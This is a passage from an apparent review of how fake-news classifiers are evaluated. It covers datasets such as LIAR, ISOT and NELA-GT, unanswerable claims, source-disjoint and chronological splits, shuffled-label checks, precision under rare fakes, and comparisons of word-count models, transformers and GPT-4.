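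Hasan and colleagues compare this with the 62.0% that an earlier benchmark study reported for RoBERTa. They conclude that the text itself limits performance and that a larger model would not help much, but they did not train a transformer. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, fine-tuned nine transformers and got between 61.1% and 66.7%, so a good one may add a few points. The general conclusion holds, since even the best of these scores is more than 30 points below what simple models get on ISOT.

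With all six labels, no classifier in Hasan and colleagues' experiments got more than 26.2% right, compared with 20.8% for always giving the most common label. Their headline figure is a weighted F1 of 32%, but the model that achieved it had an accuracy of 23%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the accuracies are the safer guide. Some of the six labels differ in ways that have little to do with truth. PolitiFact rates a false statement "pants on fire" if it is also ridiculous, so *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges that label with "false".

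Several of the classifiers fit the training statements almost perfectly but failed on new ones. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, correctly classified 99.9% of the training statements and 24.9% of the test statements. It had memorised individual statements, and the words it relied on predicted very little even within LIAR. Hasan and colleagues call this shortcut learning, but a shortcut in the usual sense would also work on the test statements, which come from the same source.

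Some entries in LIAR are not claims. In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the truth of the dataset's 1,267 test statements, and it gave no usable rating for 69. One of the researchers read all 69 and judged that none could be assessed without more information. They include "On banning earmarks" and "On redistricting", which look like PolitiFact headings, and a sentence whose unnamed speaker takes credit for opposing "these big bank bailouts".

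### Claims that nobody can judge from the text

Thibault and colleagues extended this check to 29 datasets of claims. Eight people, three of the authors and five colleagues, read 1,230 claims, about 42 from each dataset. They sorted them into three groups:

- **Feasible:** the claim contains enough context to judge. An example is a report that Bill Clinton had died of poisoning and that the death was a homicide.
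- **Feasible with web search:** something is missing, but a search could supply it. One claim mentions a law that let people go running during Spain's state of alarm without naming the law.
- **Not feasible:** the claim is too vague even with a search. "The cases are going up but it's because the testing is going up" may be true of one country in one month and false of another.

All eight put at least half of their claims outside the first group, and a language model that sorted 8,700 claims in the same way produced the same result. So on at least half of these claims, a text-only classifier has to guess or rely on wording that happens to correlate with the label.

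Annotators who judged the same claim agreed a moderate 77% of the time. When they disagreed, the minority could be right, because one plausible second reading is enough to make a claim ambiguous. Instead of taking the usual majority vote, Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated each dataset's share of feasible claims twice, counting disagreements first as feasible and then as not feasible, and used the average.

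Even with web search, fewer than 75% of the claims were feasible in most of the datasets, including LIAR, Twitter15 and TruthSeeker2023. The researchers had set 75% as a generous minimum, which FEVER met.

Articles did better because they usually name the people, places and dates involved, though only the language model judged them. ISOT passed this test but failed the other two. Someone with evidence could check most of its articles, but a classifier can predict the labels without evidence because they follow the publisher. Of the nine article datasets, only FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, passed all three tests.

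Unanswerable claims can favour one classifier over another, as well as add noise to the scores. Pelrine and colleagues collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements, called LIAR-New, and sorted them by hand into 927 that a reader could judge, 581 that were hard to judge and 449 that were impossible to judge. GPT-4 was right on 91% of the possible statements and 71% of the impossible ones. A version of RoBERTa trained on LIAR did better on the impossible statements, getting 84% right compared with 79% of the possible ones. Its macro F1 differed even more, at 72% on the impossible statements and 57% on the possible ones, so a higher share of false statements among the impossible ones doesn't fully explain the result.

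RoBERTa must have used wording patterns that correlate with PolitiFact's verdicts. One such pattern may be the style of social media posts, since *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* notes that PolitiFact rated most of the posts it checked as fake. LIAR therefore contains shortcuts even though it passes the keyword test. These shortcuts are weak within LIAR, but a text-only model has nothing else to use on impossible statements.

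### What a low score from a simple model means

A dataset with randomly assigned labels would pass both the keyword test and the date test. A low score from a simple model is therefore a good sign only if a person or model with more information can label the items correctly.

Thibault and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on most of their claim datasets, with and without a web search tool, and never trained it on their labels. It could not have learned from those labels that "steve" means false. Comparing its F1 with the keyword scores gives a rough way to tell the cases apart:

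| Dataset | 40 words | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 41.3% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| LIAR-New | 48.1% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LIAR | 39.5% | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| Twitter16 | 66.4% | 55.8% | 49.2% |
| IFND | 82.2% | 42.0% | 56.5% |

On FEVER, common words don't help predict the labels but world knowledge helps a lot, as expected of a sound benchmark. GPT-4 may have seen FEVER's labels during its original training, which would inflate its score. On IFND, a classifier using forty words beats a large language model with a search engine by 26 points, so the labels must depend on something other than truth. On LIAR, every method does badly, which could mean that the labels are bad or that the items lack necessary information.

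An experiment by Pelrine and colleagues in 2023 helps separate the two for LIAR-New, which has the same source and rating scale. They gave GPT-4 PolitiFact's own article about each statement, with the final verdict removed. Macro F1 rose to 90.7%, compared with 60% to 69% for the statement alone. Part of the rise came from using a newer version of GPT-4, since the older one reached only 78.7% with the article. A fact-check also tends to make its conclusion obvious long before the verdict, so the experiment partly tests reading comprehension. Still, the articles could not have helped this much if PolitiFact's ratings were arbitrary. Most of the labels are probably sound, but the statements are too short to justify them.

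A correct label that depends on missing context is no better than a wrong one for a text-only classifier. Two annotators reviewed 100 LIAR-New statements on which GPT-4 with web search had contradicted PolitiFact, and they found GPT-4's reasoning valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the text did not mention the video and was true on its own. In a similar case from LIAR, PolitiFact rated a claim about monthly inflation mostly true in April 2022, but the claim was no longer true by January 2024.

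Unanswerable items also limit the score of a classifier that judges only by the facts. If a share u of the items is impossible to judge and the two labels are equally common among them, a perfect fact-checker that guesses on those items will get 1 − u/2 right on average. For LIAR-New, where 23% of the statements are impossible to judge, that is about 89%. A model that exploits the wording can score higher even if it is worse at checking facts. A gap of a point or two between models on such data is weak evidence that one is better at detecting falsehood.

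Thibault and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a score also read at least 50 random examples, 25 that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong, each with its text, label and prediction. This takes less than an hour for short claims and would soon turn up entries like "On banning earmarks". The correct predictions deserve as much attention as the errors, because a model that relies on a giveaway word will mostly be right.

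## Splitting the data and reading the score

A random split puts articles from every publisher, topic and month into both the training set and the test set, so a classifier that has only learned to recognise publishers can still score well. To find out whether it works on new publishers or topics, a builder has to test it on publishers or topics left out of the training set.

| Split | What is new in the test set | What a good score shows |
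|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual articles | The classifier can label more articles from the same collection |
| Source-disjoint | Publishers | It does not need to have seen a publisher before |
| Topic-disjoint | Subjects | It does not need the names and vocabulary of its training topics |
| Chronological | Later articles | It copes with changes in the news over the period tested |
| Cross-corpus | Usually publishers, topics, dates and labelling method together | It has learned something that holds beyond one dataset |

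A source-disjoint split puts all articles from a publisher in the same set, whether training, validation or test. ISOT can't be split this way. All its real articles come from Reuters, so putting Reuters in the test set would leave no real articles to train on.

### New publishers

*Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020) compares three ways of splitting a corpus of 103,219 articles. About half the articles come from 205 websites that PolitiFact listed as fake news or impostor sites, and the rest from 18 outlets that more Americans trusted than distrusted in a survey. A logistic regression on sequences of up to three words classified 99.1% of articles correctly in a random split and 98.9% on new topics, but only 70.8% on new publishers. Accuracy probably fell so little on new topics because the classifier had already seen other articles from the same publishers.

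Przybyła also trained a logistic regression on style features, such as part-of-speech sequences and word categories. It scored 92.7% in the random split, 91.7% on new topics and 81.0% on new publishers. The random split therefore favours the word classifier by six points, although the style classifier is ten points better on websites that neither was trained on. New websites are common in practice, since fewer than a quarter of the sites on PolitiFact's 2017 list were still active in 2019.

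The 81% doesn't contradict Potthast and colleagues' failure to detect fake articles by style, because Przybyła labelled articles by publisher. The classifier therefore never has to separate a site's false articles from its accurate ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared random and source-disjoint splits on the 2018 edition of NELA-GT. They used equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They repeated the source-disjoint split five times with different publishers. The table gives the mean accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the five runs. The last column comes from a separate experiment with shuffled labels.

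| Classifier | Input | Random split | Source-disjoint split | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Headline | 77.5% | 67.2% ± 4.1 | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | Headline | 85.2% | 70.4% ± 4.3 | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% ± 11.9 | 95.0% |

Logistic regression lost ten points on new publishers, and RoBERTa with the full article lost more than sixteen. RoBERTa's results ranged from over 90% in its best run to under 60% in its worst. A classifier tends to get most of a publisher's articles right or most of them wrong, so the uncertainty in the score depends more on the number of test publishers than on the number of articles. With five runs, the mean of 80.4% has a standard error of about five points. A score from a single source-disjoint split may be too high or too low by ten points or more by chance. Przybyła's result needs the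 same caution, because each test set contained only three or four of the 18 trusted outlets.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a new site is easy to classify when it resembles a training site with the same label. For each test site, they divided the distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. This ratio was about twice as high for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best as for the ten it classified worst. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because they calculated the distances from RoBERTa's own representations of the articles, which were trained to predict these labels. A site that RoBERTa misclassifies will therefore tend to lie close to training sites with the opposite label.

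They also tried labelling each new site by a majority vote over its articles. This raised the accuracy of the headline-based logistic regression to 79%, but always choosing the more common label would get 69% of the sites right. Accuracy was lower for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and newly launched sites usually have few.

### What shuffled labels reveal

The drop on new publishers suggests that the models had memorised the ones in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels among publishers, so that a careful newspaper might count as unreliable and a hoax site as reliable. They gave every article its publisher's new label, then trained and tested the models on a random split as before.

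After the shuffle, an article's truth or quality can predict its label only by accident. A model can do well only by learning which publisher has which label, or by learning topics and phrases that identify the publisher. RoBERTa with the full article still got 95.0% right, compared with 96.9% with the true labels. The 96.9% is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about reliability, since memorising publishers could produce nearly the same score.

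The experiment with shuffled labels shows what RoBERTa can do, but it doesn't show everything RoBERTa learned from the true labels. With the true labels, it scored 80.4% on new publishers, well above guessing, so some of what it learned applies to unfamiliar sites. The gap between the scores with true and shuffled labels roughly measures how much the classifiers gain from features common to reliable sites or to unreliable ones. For logistic regression on headlines, that gap is eleven points. A short headline often doesn't identify its publisher, so the model gains more from features that several sites share.

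These results seem to conflict with those in *Yesterday's News*, where models were poor at naming an article's publisher. But that study masked publishers' references to themselves and kept most of the network's weights fixed, whereas Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten passes over the data. Naming one of several hundred publishers is also harder than giving one of two labels, because a model can label an article correctly if it narrows the publisher down to a few sites with the same label.

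Anyone with publisher-level labels can run this check by adding one line of code that shuffles the labels among publishers before training. If the score hardly changes, a random split of that dataset cannot show whether a classifier detects reliability or only recognizes publishers.

### Rankings that change with the test

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested five published classifiers on two datasets with publisher-level labels. One has 304,100 articles from 130 sites in NELA-GT, and the other has 231,600 articles from 1,390 sites, which they found through tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton before the 2016 election. They used a random split, a split by date, and a source-disjoint split that held out a tenth of the sites.

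Three of the five classifiers use only the text. The one based on n-grams had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on NELA-GT in the random split and 0.72 on new publishers, even though Bozarth and Budak had first deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites. They suggest that other habits still identified the publishers, such as the New York Times's custom of calling the president "Mr." The scores of a classifier based on style and psychological word categories varied less. On the election dataset, its ROC-AUC was 0.80 in the random split, 0.82 on later articles and 0.73 on new publishers.

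The choice of dataset had a similar effect. A classifier that combines style measures with word vectors reached 0.96 on NELA-GT but only 0.78 on the election articles, both with random splits. Reliable and unreliable sites in the election dataset wrote about the same two candidates, so topic probably helped less.

The ranking also depended on the measure. On new publishers in the election dataset, a classifier that uses social media posts came second of the five by ROC-AUC and fourth by F1. It had the highest precision and the lowest recall, so it flagged few articles but was more often right about them. An advertising company that cuts off payments to fake news sites would want high precision, while a researcher looking for possible fake news to check by hand would prefer high recall.

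### New topics, later dates and other kinds of publisher

*Yesterday's News* compares more kinds of split on a larger scale, with 4.2 million NELA articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. The proportion of unreliable articles differs between some of its tests, so the study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive to this than F1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

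TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the table, "familiar articles" resemble the training set and "held-out articles" are of a kind the model never saw. The model is a transformer with most of its weights fixed.

| Held out of training | Familiar articles | Held-out articles |
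|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The smallest publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| All other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Scores did not fall when a pandemic brought many new words into the news. They fell much more when a whole political side was held out than when the smallest publishers were. A source-disjoint split can therefore be too easy if the held-out publishers resemble the ones in training. Holding out only small publishers lowered MCC by 0.10, but when the training set kept just the largest publisher of each type, the drop grew to 0.5. ISOT is closer to the second case because its real articles all come from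 one publisher.

The drop in score when models are tested on other years is mostly due to the earliest editions of the dataset. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on any of those three years, while models trained on any year after 2017 scored at most 0.34 on 2017. The researchers suspect that differences between the editions explain this, and scores are higher when the training and test years share more publishers. Zhou and colleagues likewise found no clear decline when they trained models on 2018 articles and tested them on each month of 2019.

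Bozarth and Budak found that their n-gram and word-vector classifiers performed worse on later articles. But they chose the cut-off dates at random, and an early cut-off leaves less training data, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

A chronological test is often the closest to real use, because a working classifier labels articles published after its training data. But it is realistic only if the set of publishers changes too. When the same outlets appear before and after the cut-off, the classifier can still predict the label from their house style. Fake news sites close and reopen under new names, so a test on a fixed list of outlets misses much of what would go wrong in use. Testing on later articles from publishers absent from the training set accounts for changes in both time and publisher.

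### Separating a changed class prior from a worse classifier

Verma used ISOT's subject field to test linear models on new topics. The training set had Reuters articles on American politics and fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set had Reuters world news and the fake articles from the other three subjects. Verma also ran a chronological test. The table shows the results for the best linear model, the passive-aggressive classifier.

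| Test | Share of fakes | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with 46.1% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 99.05% | 99.05% |
| New topics | 11.9% | 70.1% | 95.0% | 80.67% | 94.27% |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 97.74% | 99.14% |

F1 fell by 18 points on new topics, almost entirely because precision fell. But the class prior, the share of fake items in the set, also changed. When a set has more real articles per fake one, the same false positive rate produces more false alarms per correct detection, so precision falls even if the classifier is no worse.

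Prior-matching removes this effect by giving both test sets the same share of fakes:

1. Keep all the fake articles in the new test set, here about 1,310.
2. Draw real articles at random until fakes make up 46.1% of the total, as in the random test. This takes about 1,530 of the 9,710 real articles.
3. Calculate F1 on this smaller set, using the predictions the classifier has already made.
4. Repeat with fresh draws (20 in Verma's case) and take the average.

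The classifier catches about 1,246 of the fakes whether the test set has 9,710 real articles or 1,530. It wrongly flags 5.5% of the real articles, which is 532 in the larger set and 84 in the smaller one. Precision is therefore higher in the smaller set, at 94% instead of 70%, and F1 rises to 94.27%.

Prior-matching recovers nearly 14 of the 18 lost points, so Verma attributes most of the fall to the changed prior and a badly placed threshold. But how much of the fall each factor explains depends on the order in which they are calculated. If the classifier kept its error rates from the random test and only the prior fell to 11.9%, F1 would be about 97.3%, a loss of less than two points. The higher error rates alone would lower F1 by about five points. Together, the two changes lower it by 18, because the topic test has six times as many real articles per fake and the classifier wrongly flags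 almost ten times as large a share of the real ones. The chronological test supports this reading, since it has nearly the same prior as the topic test but an F1 of 97.74%.

The best possible threshold for the new topics would raise F1 from 80.67% to 88.87%. Finding that threshold, however, requires labelled articles on those topics, not just a validation set taken from the training topics.

Verma also reports that average precision fell from 99.95% to 94.75%. This 5.2-point loss depends somewhat on the share of fakes, although Verma treats it as independent. A random ranking has an average precision equal to that share, so the measure tends to fall as fakes become rarer. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of fakes, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872. But about 30% of the articles the classifier flagged as fake were real, so a high ROC-AUC alone doesn't show that a threshold is usable.

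The topic test probably still overstates how well the classifiers would do on new publishers, because Reuters wrote the real articles in both halves. Even on this test, DistilBERT's score fell more than the linear model's. The chronological test, once matched, showed no drop, as expected if house style hardly changed during the period.

F1 can also be misleadingly high when the positive class is in the majority. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on word vectors to detect propaganda. It had an F1 of 88.5% and an accuracy of 79.45% in a random split, but an F1 of 0% and an accuracy of 20.54% on new publishers. The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%. If propaganda makes up 79.45% of each test set, a program that always answers "propaganda" gets an F1 of 88.5% and an accuracy of 79.45%, and one that always answers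 "reliable" gets 0% and 20.5%. The network had evidently learned nothing in either case, and F1 fell because its constant answer changed from "propaganda" to "reliable".

Faye and colleagues conclude that adding measures of genre, topic and persuasion techniques makes the classifier more robust. Their fuller model's accuracy ranged from 69.9% to 79.45% across the four splits, so it never beat the constant answer either.

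### Testing on another dataset

For a cross-corpus test, Verma trained two linear models and DistilBERT on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 LIAR statements. The models' ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. None reached the 56.4% accuracy of calling every statement real.

This is good evidence that a 99% score on ISOT does not carry over to checking political claims. It is weaker evidence about new publishers, because much else changed at the same time. ISOT articles average 415 words and LIAR statements 18, so the statements are too short to contain most of the newswire and web page habits that the models had learned. Verma checked that every statement contains at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one familiar word is very little evidence for a classifier to use. The labels also differ, since ISOT's come from publishers and LIAR's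 from fact-checkers. Even models trained on LIAR do poorly on it, so a model trained on other data could hardly have done well, regardless of what it had learned.

Losses are smaller, but still large, when the datasets are more similar. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained models on four English fake news datasets and found that performance fell by 20% when they tested across datasets. According to *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025), in 2022 Hoy and Koulouri found that accuracy dropped by about 30% between political news datasets. Their word-based models were more sensitive to topic than their style-based models, but both generalised poorly.

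A low cross-corpus score can result from any of the differences between the datasets. The cause is easier to identify if the second dataset has texts of similar length and a similar definition of "fake", and if the classifier is also given a source-disjoint test on the first dataset. A high score can be misleading if the two datasets share an artefact. For example, a classifier that recognises Reuters articles would do well on any two datasets that take their real news from Reuters.

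### How often an alarm would be right

Most benchmarks are about half fake, but a stream of ordinary news would presumably contain far fewer fakes. To estimate precision at a different prior, a builder needs only the recall R, the false-positive rate F and the expected share of fakes π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the passive-aggressive classifier reads 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 (1%) are fake. In the random test, it caught 3,536 of 3,580 fakes and wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles. For the topic test, Verma reports a recall (the share of fakes caught) of 94.98% and a balanced accuracy of 94.75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of real articles classified correctly, so that share is 2 × 94.75 − 94.98, or 94.52%, and the false-positive rate is 5.48%.

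| | Error rates from the random test | Error rates from the topic test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.77% | 94.98% |
| False-positive rate | 0.573% | 5.48% |
| Fake articles flagged | 1,000 × 0.9877 = 988 | 1,000 × 0.9498 = 950 |
| Real articles flagged | 99,000 × 0.00573 = 568 | 99,000 × 0.0548 = 5,425 |
| Precision | 988 / 1,556 = 63.5% | 950 / 6,375 = 14.9% |

With the error rates behind the 99% F1, about 64% of the alarms would be correct. With those from the topic test, about 15% would be, which means more than five false alarms for every fake article caught. Nearly all of this difference comes from the false-positive rate rather than recall. If only one article in a thousand were fake, even the error rates from the random test would give a precision of about 15%.

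The 64% is also uncertain because it rests on only 24 false positives. Allowing only for chance, the true false-positive rate could easily be a third lower or 50% higher than measured, which would put precision anywhere between about 54% and 73%. A builder who expects fakes to be rare therefore needs a test set with many real articles, which should also come from many publishers. All the real articles in both of Verma's tests are from Reuters, so the false-positive rate for blogs or local papers is probably higher.

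False alarms may also be more common for some publishers than for others. All five classifiers that Bozarth and Budak tested wrongly flagged articles from right-leaning credible sites more often than articles from left-leaning ones, and four of the five wrongly flagged articles from small sites more often than articles from large ones. The classifier with the highest F1 on new publishers, 0.42, relies on who shared each article. Its false-positive rate was 40 percentage points higher for right-leaning credible sites than for left-leaning ones. The style classifier, which had an F1 of 0.39, showed a difference of 10 points, which could be due to chance.

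## Choosing between word counts, fine-tuned transformers and large language models

Fine-tuned transformers usually beat word counts when the training and test items come from the same dataset, but the margin is often small, and word counts can do better on new topics. Large language models can classify articles without labelled examples, so they don't learn a dataset's artefacts from its labels, but they cost far more per article.

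### Twelve models on the same headlines

Iceland trained six transformers and six older classifiers on five datasets, using only titles or short statements. The transformers were BERT, RoBERTa and four related networks. The older classifiers used the TF-IDF values of words. The table gives the best accuracy in each group.

| Dataset | Items | Always the more common label | Best older classifier | Best transformer |
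|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 | 52.3% | 95.2% (SVM) | 99.9% (four models) |
| LIAR, without the two middle labels | 8,061 | 55.9% | 64.4% (SVM) | 69.7% (CT-BERT) |
| "Fake News", from Kaggle | 20,242 | 51.3% | 93.5% (random forest) | 96.4% (CT-BERT) |
| FakeNewsNet | 23,196 | 75.2% | 84.0% (SVM) | 85.3% (BERT, DeBERTa) |
| COVID-19 news | 3,118 | 66.1% | 73.7% (random forest) | 80.3% (CT-BERT) |

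A transformer scored highest on every dataset, by 1.3 to 6.6 points, but the comparison somewhat favours the transformers. CT-BERT is the large version of BERT, pretrained on 22.5 million tweets about the coronavirus, while the other five transformers are smaller "base" versions. That pretraining probably explains its lead on COVID-19 news, where the next best transformer scored 77.9%. The older classifiers include neither logistic regression nor a linear SVM (Iceland's SVM is nonlinear).

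Some of these datasets also contain words that give away the label. One of the older classifiers, AdaBoost, combines 50 small decision trees that each test for a single word. On the Kaggle dataset, the first tree tests for "york" and gets 80% of the training titles right. The second tests for "breitbart". Presumably many titles still included the name of the New York Times or Breitbart. Any of the twelve models could use those names, so the three-point gap on this dataset is weak evidence of which model is better at detecting fake news. On LIAR, the first tree tests for "percent" and gets 56% right, about the same as giving every statement the more common label.

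For *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection*, Khan and colleagues compared 19 models on LIAR and two sets of full articles. Fake or Real News has 6,335 articles, mostly from around the 2016 US election. The combined corpus has 79,548 articles on many subjects. These are the accuracies of six of the models:

| Model | LIAR | Fake or Real News | Combined corpus |
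|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on bigrams | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| Bi-LSTM | 58% | 85% | 95% |
| ELMo | 61% | 93% | 91% |
| DistilBERT | 60% | 95% | 93% |
| BERT | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| RoBERTa | 62% | 98% | 96% |

The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes the words in order, once forwards and once backwards. Only its word vectors are pretrained.

Khan and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do significantly better on all three datasets, but their figures support this only for Fake or Real News. On the combined corpus, naive Bayes ties with DistilBERT and beats ELMo, and the Bi-LSTM ties with BERT. They tested n-grams only with naive Bayes. Their SVM and logistic regression used counts of features such as word length and parts of speech, and scored between 66% and 76% on the two sets of articles. On ISOT, Verma's linear SVM scored three F1 points higher than naive Bayes with the same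 n-grams. A similar gain here would let an n-gram SVM match RoBERTa on the combined corpus, but not on Fake or Real News.

A builder can also combine several kinds of model. In *DRES*, Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues (2025) trained ten types of classifier on each of 14 text representations, from simple word vectors to large language models. For each new item, their system finds the most similar training items under every representation and picks the representation in which those items are easiest to classify. It then takes a majority vote among the classifiers that do best on similar items. On tweets about COVID-19, it reached an F1 of 97.3%, compared with 94.4% for BERT and 93.3% for an SVM on TF-IDF values. But the BERT and SVM figures come from separate papers, and the *DRES* ablation table lists 96.1% for the same system. Combining all 140 classifiers for every item scored 94.1%, no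 better than BERT alone. Farhangian and colleagues trained and tested the system on the same dataset each time, so its performance on new publishers is unknown.

### What word counts cannot represent

Word counts handle negation badly. A linear classifier gives the word "not" a single weight, so "not" pushes the score of every article containing it in the same direction. If a court has blocked a law and the Senate has rejected a bill, negating "the court blocked the law" makes a true sentence false, while negating "the Senate passed the bill" makes a false sentence true. "Not" would have to push the first score towards fake and the second towards real, which a single weight cannot do.

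Bigrams help a little, because "not block" and "not pass" can each have their own weight. But each pair has to occur often enough in the training set, and the pair is lost if other words come between, as in "the court did not, according to two of its judges, block the law". A stop list that contains "not" removes the negation altogether.

A transformer can represent the difference between a court blocking a law and not blocking it, because self-attention lets a "not" several words away change the vector for "block". This doesn't show whether the court actually blocked the law. The distinction is most useful when the model can compare the sentence with evidence or with something it learned in pretraining.

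Pretraining also represents words used in similar ways, such as "doctor" and "physician", with similar numbers. What a model learns about one during fine-tuning can then carry over to the other, while a word-count table has a separate column for each. This transfer should help most when labelled examples are few. On the Fake or Real News dataset, Khan and colleagues found that RoBERTa exceeded 90% accuracy with 500 training articles, while naive Bayes reached 65%. With 5,000 articles, RoBERTa reached 98%.

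Word counts don't always need that much more data, since Verma's logistic regression had an F1 of 93.3% with 543 ISOT articles. RoBERTa's score also doesn't show that it used negation or meaning. The real articles in Fake or Real News come from outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian, and the fake ones from a Kaggle collection, so RoBERTa may have needed fewer examples to learn to recognise the publishers.

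### DistilBERT on new topics

Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT on the same ISOT articles and splits as the linear models, with the same giveaways removed. Unlike the linear models, the transformer also received punctuation and digits. The table compares it with the best linear model, the passive-aggressive classifier.

| Test | Measure | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | F1 | 99.05% | 99.93% |
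| Later dates | F1 | 97.74% | 99.22% |
| New topics | F1 on the validation set | 99.28% | 99.95% |
| New topics | F1 | 80.67% | 25.92% |
| New topics | F1 with 46.1% fakes | 94.27% | 68.86% |
| New topics | F1 at the best possible threshold | 88.87% | 80.23% |
| New topics | Average precision | 94.75% | 87.11% |

On new topics, DistilBERT caught 99.9% of the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones. It labelled roughly four in five test articles fake, although only 12% were. On a test set with the same share of fakes as the random split, its F1 rises to 68.9%, but labelling every article fake would score 63.1%.

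Much of DistilBERT's collapse in F1 on the new topics comes from the classification threshold. It still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 compared with 0.987 for the linear model. A builder who could label some articles on the new topics and move the threshold would recover most of the lost F1, but the linear model would still be ahead. Across five training runs with different random seeds, DistilBERT's average precision had a mean of 86.1% and a maximum of 92.3%, below the linear model's 94.75%.

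The validation score did not reveal the problem. The validation articles came from the training topics, as they must when nobody has labelled articles on the new topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was slightly higher than in the random split. Anyone who used this score to choose between the two models would have picked the wrong one. Holding out one of the training topics for validation might have revealed the problem.

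DistilBERT seems to have relied heavily on topic. All its real training articles were about American politics, so it may have learned to treat anything else as fake. Verma concludes that the larger model learned the publishers' signatures more sharply, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Reuters wrote the real articles in both halves of this test. A model that had learned only Reuters' house style should have recognised its world news as real too.

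Verma also rules out the limit of 256 word fragments as a cause, because doubling it hardly changed the F1 in the random split. But the F1 in that split had almost no room to improve, and Verma did not repeat the check on new topics.

The experiment shows that a one-point lead on a random split is a poor reason to prefer a transformer. It doesn't show that transformers in general do worse on unfamiliar news, because it covers one small transformer, trained with two passes over the data and no tuning. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on new publishers, RoBERTa lost more accuracy than logistic regression but stayed slightly ahead on headlines.

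### Whether boosted trees transfer better

Iceland also tested each of the twelve models on the four datasets it was not trained on, and concluded that older classifiers transfer better than transformers. The two boosted-tree models, AdaBoost and XGBoost, transferred best. AdaBoost models trained on ISOT, LIAR or the Kaggle dataset all had an F1 of at least 74.8% on FakeNewsNet and on COVID-19 news. Most of the transformers' scores on unfamiliar datasets were close to 50%, which Iceland equates with guessing.

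These F1 scores appear to treat true news as the positive class. Iceland remarks that F1 would be zero on a test set containing only fake titles, which is correct only if "true" is the positive label. A program that labels everything true has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of true items, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That gives 86% on FakeNewsNet, which is 75.2% true, and 80% on the COVID-19 set, which is 66.1% true. AdaBoost's minimum of 74.8% is therefore below what a program could score without reading the text.

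AdaBoost was probably close to a program that always answers "true". Between 74% and 88% of the titles in these two datasets contain none of the words that its trees test for. Those titles all get the same label, which must be "true", because a default of "fake" would have kept the F1 below 60%. The models trained on LIAR also scored higher on FakeNewsNet than on LIAR itself. This would be expected if they mostly answered "true", because FakeNewsNet has a larger share of true items.

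Tossing a coin for each title gives an F1 of about 60% on FakeNewsNet and 57% on the COVID-19 set, not 50%. A transformer with an F1 near 50% on FakeNewsNet would have labelled more than half of the real titles fake, the same kind of error that DistilBERT made on Reuters world news. The transformers may therefore have transferred badly. But AdaBoost's scores don't show that it did better, because it tended to label titles true, which happened to suit the two test sets. Balanced accuracy or MCC would settle the question, since a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the first and zero on the second.

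### Asking a large language model

A large language model can classify an article without labelled examples if the user gives it the text and asks whether it is fake. It can draw on what it learned in pretraining, and with a search tool it can also look for evidence, which neither word counts nor a fine-tuned BERT can do.

Thibault and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 sets of claims, with and without web search. Search raised F1 on 14 sets and lowered it on 10, and the average change was close to zero. The largest gain was 14.5 points, on IFND, and the largest loss was 18.5 points, on PubHealthTab.

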